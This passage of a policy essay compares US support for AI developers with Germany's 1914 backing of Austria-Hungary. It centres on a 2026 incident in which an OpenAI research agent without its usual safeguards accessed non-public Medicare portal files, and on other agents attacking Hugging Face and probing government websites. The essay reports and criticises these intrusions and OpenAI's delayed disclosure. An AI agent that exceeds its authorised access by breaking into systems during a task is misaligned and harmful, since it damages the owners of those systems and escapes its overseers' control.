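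Sacks refused the guarantee, so this was not a blank cheque. But lenders may expect a rescue anyway. If OpenAI's collapse threatened the banks and suppliers that had financed it, a later government might find it hard to refuse to help. Lenders who expect this will charge OpenAI less interest now, so it can borrow and build more than it otherwise would. Sacks's argument is also weaker if demand for AI falls and all five companies get into trouble together.

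### Legal shelter

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Attorney General Pam Bondi announced it on 9 January 2026. Her successor, Todd Blanche, created a new Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, mainly to coordinate action against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The new body has taken over the earlier task force's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. It will also coordinate the department's civil lawsuits about AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

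Under the memorandum, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. This could prevent overlapping cases. It could also let senior officials stop a case against a favoured company, though no evidence has emerged that they have. The memorandum gives developers no immunity, and Blanche listed companies that break the law among the task force's targets. The lawsuits against state laws are a clearer example of legal protection, because a successful one would free developers from a duty they now have.

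Some legal protection makes other people safer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, gives companies specific protections when they share information about cyber threats. Congress had extended it only until early December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. A company may keep quiet about a breach if it expects to be sued for admitting it, so protecting prompt reporting can be sensible. But protecting the company from paying for the breach would give it less reason to prevent one.

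Even without special legal protection, a company can leave others to bear the damage it causes, because its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, other people would have to bear at least nine-tenths of it. Legal protection therefore changes a developer's incentives most for accidents it could afford to pay for.

### Foreign regulators and a refusal to slow down

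On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and restrictions on access to American chips for countries whose digital taxes and market rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. He was not objecting to AI safety laws, but a government drafting an AI law would have to consider whether he might object to that too.

Washington had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and its other new rules for technology companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

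Trump opposed slowing AI development even more openly in September 2026. He told a technology summit in Los Angeles by phone that fears of AI taking over the world were "a hoax". He accepted that "we have to be careful", but said this did not mean "we're going to stop an industry". Later that month, he attacked calls to slow AI development in a speech at the United Nations, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

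These statements may have affected how developers judged risk, even though they gave developers no money or protection from lawsuits. A company deciding whether to run a dangerous test has to consider whether the government might halt its work if the test goes wrong, and Trump made a halt seem less likely. But he could easily change his mind, so a prudent company would not rely heavily on his statements.

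### The breach of the Medicare portal

Australia has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1951. In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers assigned an internal AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the US date, 18 June, in *Press conference* (2026).

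The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That account draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks. In July, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company began searching its records for similar incidents. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, but OpenAI waited 29 days before telling Australia.

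On 10 September, at 2.42 a.m., it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon. By 15 September they had confirmed that the portal was vulnerable and told the national cyber security centre. The news reached Albanese's office nine days after the first email. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government did not fully understand what the agent had done until a technical meeting with OpenAI on 22 September, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*.

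Albanese complained to Altman by phone and made the breach public in New York on 24 September, Australian time. That was 97 days after the breach and two weeks after OpenAI's email. Government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it first.

The direct damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the files were not very sensitive and that the government had since published them. But the government had to close the portal, which many researchers used, and move its data to more secure systems. It also started a forensic investigation into whether the agent had reached anything else. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

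### The hearing in Sydney

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that his colleagues had written to technical staff because they saw the breach as a technical matter. He conceded that this was "not good enough".

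Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If victims cannot detect a breach, a developer can often avoid the consequences by keeping quiet. OpenAI reported this one and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but it chose when and how to tell them.

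Kwon said the company would now notify victims before it fully understood what had happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* adds that OpenAI had just reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. It was also monitoring agents' training in real time, spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to look for past incidents, and supporting compulsory reporting. These changes suggest that bad publicity and the threat of regulation can influence a developer, although Kwon was describing his own company's reforms and had an incentive to present them favourably.

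### What the two governments did

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that could impose large fines, and to require developers to report serious incidents quickly, publish their safety plans and let outside experts test their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The review also suggested a new criminal offence for companies whose failure to take reasonable precautions leads to harm by their models.

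None of this was law yet. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government was expected to introduce its bill in 2027. The Australian Federal Police had not begun a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and they saw no need for further action at that stage.

Australia also wants American AI companies to train models there because it believes this would give its authorities more "access and influence". This may be one reason for its mild response to OpenAI. Marles said the main lesson of the breach was that Australia had to work closely with the companies. But the small amount of damage and gaps in criminal law could explain the lack of charges just as well. A government afraid of driving developers away would also probably not have announced large fines for them.

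The American government seems to have said nothing publicly about the Medicare breach itself. It did respond to runaway agents more generally, because they had also got into the websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force was to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 16 October the force had begun a 120-day term and told the companies to report incidents.

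At a November meeting, the force discussed national reporting standards and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks. The administration had still not announced compulsory reporting for developers.

The breach is a clear case of risk transfer. OpenAI chose to run an agent without its usual safeguards, and an Australian agency had to deal with the result. The evidence of moral hazard is much weaker, because nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that it took fewer precautions in the expectation of American protection. Trump's September statements came three months too late to influence the company, and Sacks had refused the financial backstop.

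The Medicare breach also differed from July 1914 because the United States suffered hardly any of the harm, whereas Germany would have to fight if Austria-Hungary's plan went wrong. A home government has less reason to restrain a developer when the harm falls on foreigners, even allies. The breaches of American government websites gave Washington a more direct reason to act.

### Limits on developers and their protectors

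On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Auditors may still find problems that a company would otherwise have missed or hidden. But like Germany's appeals to Vienna in late July 1914, the accord relies on the weaker party's willingness to cooperate.

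An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry shows that federal support for the industry has limits, although it may end without a penalty.

State laws impose more definite duties. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report certain critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's definition of a critical incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one in Australia might not count.

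The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

American support threatens some of these limits. The Justice Department's lawsuits challenge state AI laws, and Trump's tariff threats could make foreign governments more reluctant to fine American companies. If either succeeded, developers would have to rely more on their own caution.

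AI developers have shown some caution. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. These pauses delayed the company's work, so they are better evidence of caution than an apology. But OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume, and its competitors did not have to stop.

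Political support for AI developers may also weaken. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that Democrats will investigate AI companies, which still need Trump for government contracts. A developer that expects weaker support next year might hurry to use the support it has now, much as Stürgkh urged his colleagues to do on 7 July 1914. It might equally become more careful, because investigators could soon read its emails.

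### How a company differs from an ally

Bethmann could advise Berchtold or threaten to abandon him, but he could not give him orders. A government with the necessary laws can order a developer to report incidents, submit to inspections or withdraw a model. It can fine or prosecute a company that refuses, without ending its other support for that company. A government that leaves a developer free to choose its risks therefore has less excuse than Germany had at the end of July 1914.

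A company also cannot declare war or mobilize an army, but its AI agents can break into a foreign government's systems in a few hours without anyone at the company deciding that they should. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, a journalist asked whether a state was behind it. Albanese could clear this up by phoning Altman, because Australia and the United States were friends and OpenAI had admitted what happened. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence. OpenAI's silence until September would have made its explanation harder to believe, and Washington could have faced a crisis over a test it knew nothing about.

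The comparison with Austria-Hungary also fails on intent, because Vienna wanted to attack Serbia, while OpenAI did not want its agent to break into the portal. OpenAI did choose the level of safeguards and supervision. A home government that wants to limit its risk should therefore set rules for those precautions, because by the time an agent misbehaves there may be nobody to persuade. The criminal offence proposed in Australia takes this approach.

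Germany had only one dependable ally, whereas the United States has several leading developers. Sacks argued against a bailout on these grounds, and the same reasoning applies to punishment, because the other companies could carry on if the government suspended one company's work. A developer would also struggle to defect to a rival power, since its chips, data centres and most of its staff are in the United States.

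Having several developers helps a government less if they all resist the same rule. It might also hesitate to punish a company if it relies on that one company's models for cyber defence or military planning, because replacing them could take months.

There is little direct evidence that such dependence has held Washington back. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it would welcome compulsory reporting, so the American government need not fear losing OpenAI by requiring it. Trump's views explain his position better. He told the Los Angeles summit that data centres make people and states wealthy, and he seems to believe that restraint would do the country more harm than good. However, companies sometimes support regulation in principle and oppose it in detail, so a strict American bill would be a better test of both the companies and the government.

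### Competition with China

The best argument for supporting developers is that a country's lead in AI benefits many people outside the company that builds the models. If Chinese developers moved well ahead, the United States and its allies could face cyberattacks and weapons they could not defend against. An American developer's shareholders would suffer only a small part of that loss, so the developer would spend too little on preventing it. A government could reasonably make up the difference with money, energy and access to land, much as it pays for an army.

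Cybersecurity makes this argument more urgent. Tony Burke, Australia's minister for home affairs and cyber security, said that AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He wanted Australia to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers did. A country whose attackers had better models than its defenders would be in serious danger, even if its own developers were commercially successful.

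Competition also gives a government a reason not to slow only its own developers. If American companies stopped training for six months and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose its lead without making the world much safer. Anyone could also keep using China's published models without safeguards. On this view, it is better for the most capable systems to belong to companies that the American government can inspect and, if necessary, prosecute.

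This is a serious case for helping developers build faster, but a much weaker one for protecting them from the consequences of careless testing. OpenAI could have emailed Services Australia in August without giving China any advantage, and it later showed it could report a breach within 48 hours. An agent that attacks hospitals or banks would also harm the country whose lead it was supposed to protect.

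Stricter rules are harder to judge. Independent tests might delay a model by weeks, and a ban on training without certain safeguards by much longer. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how large the American lead is, how quickly China would use the extra time, and how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Developers know most about the disadvantages of delay, but they also benefit from exaggerating them. A government that lets developers judge whether a delay is worth it gives them much the same freedom that Bethmann gave Vienna on 6 July.
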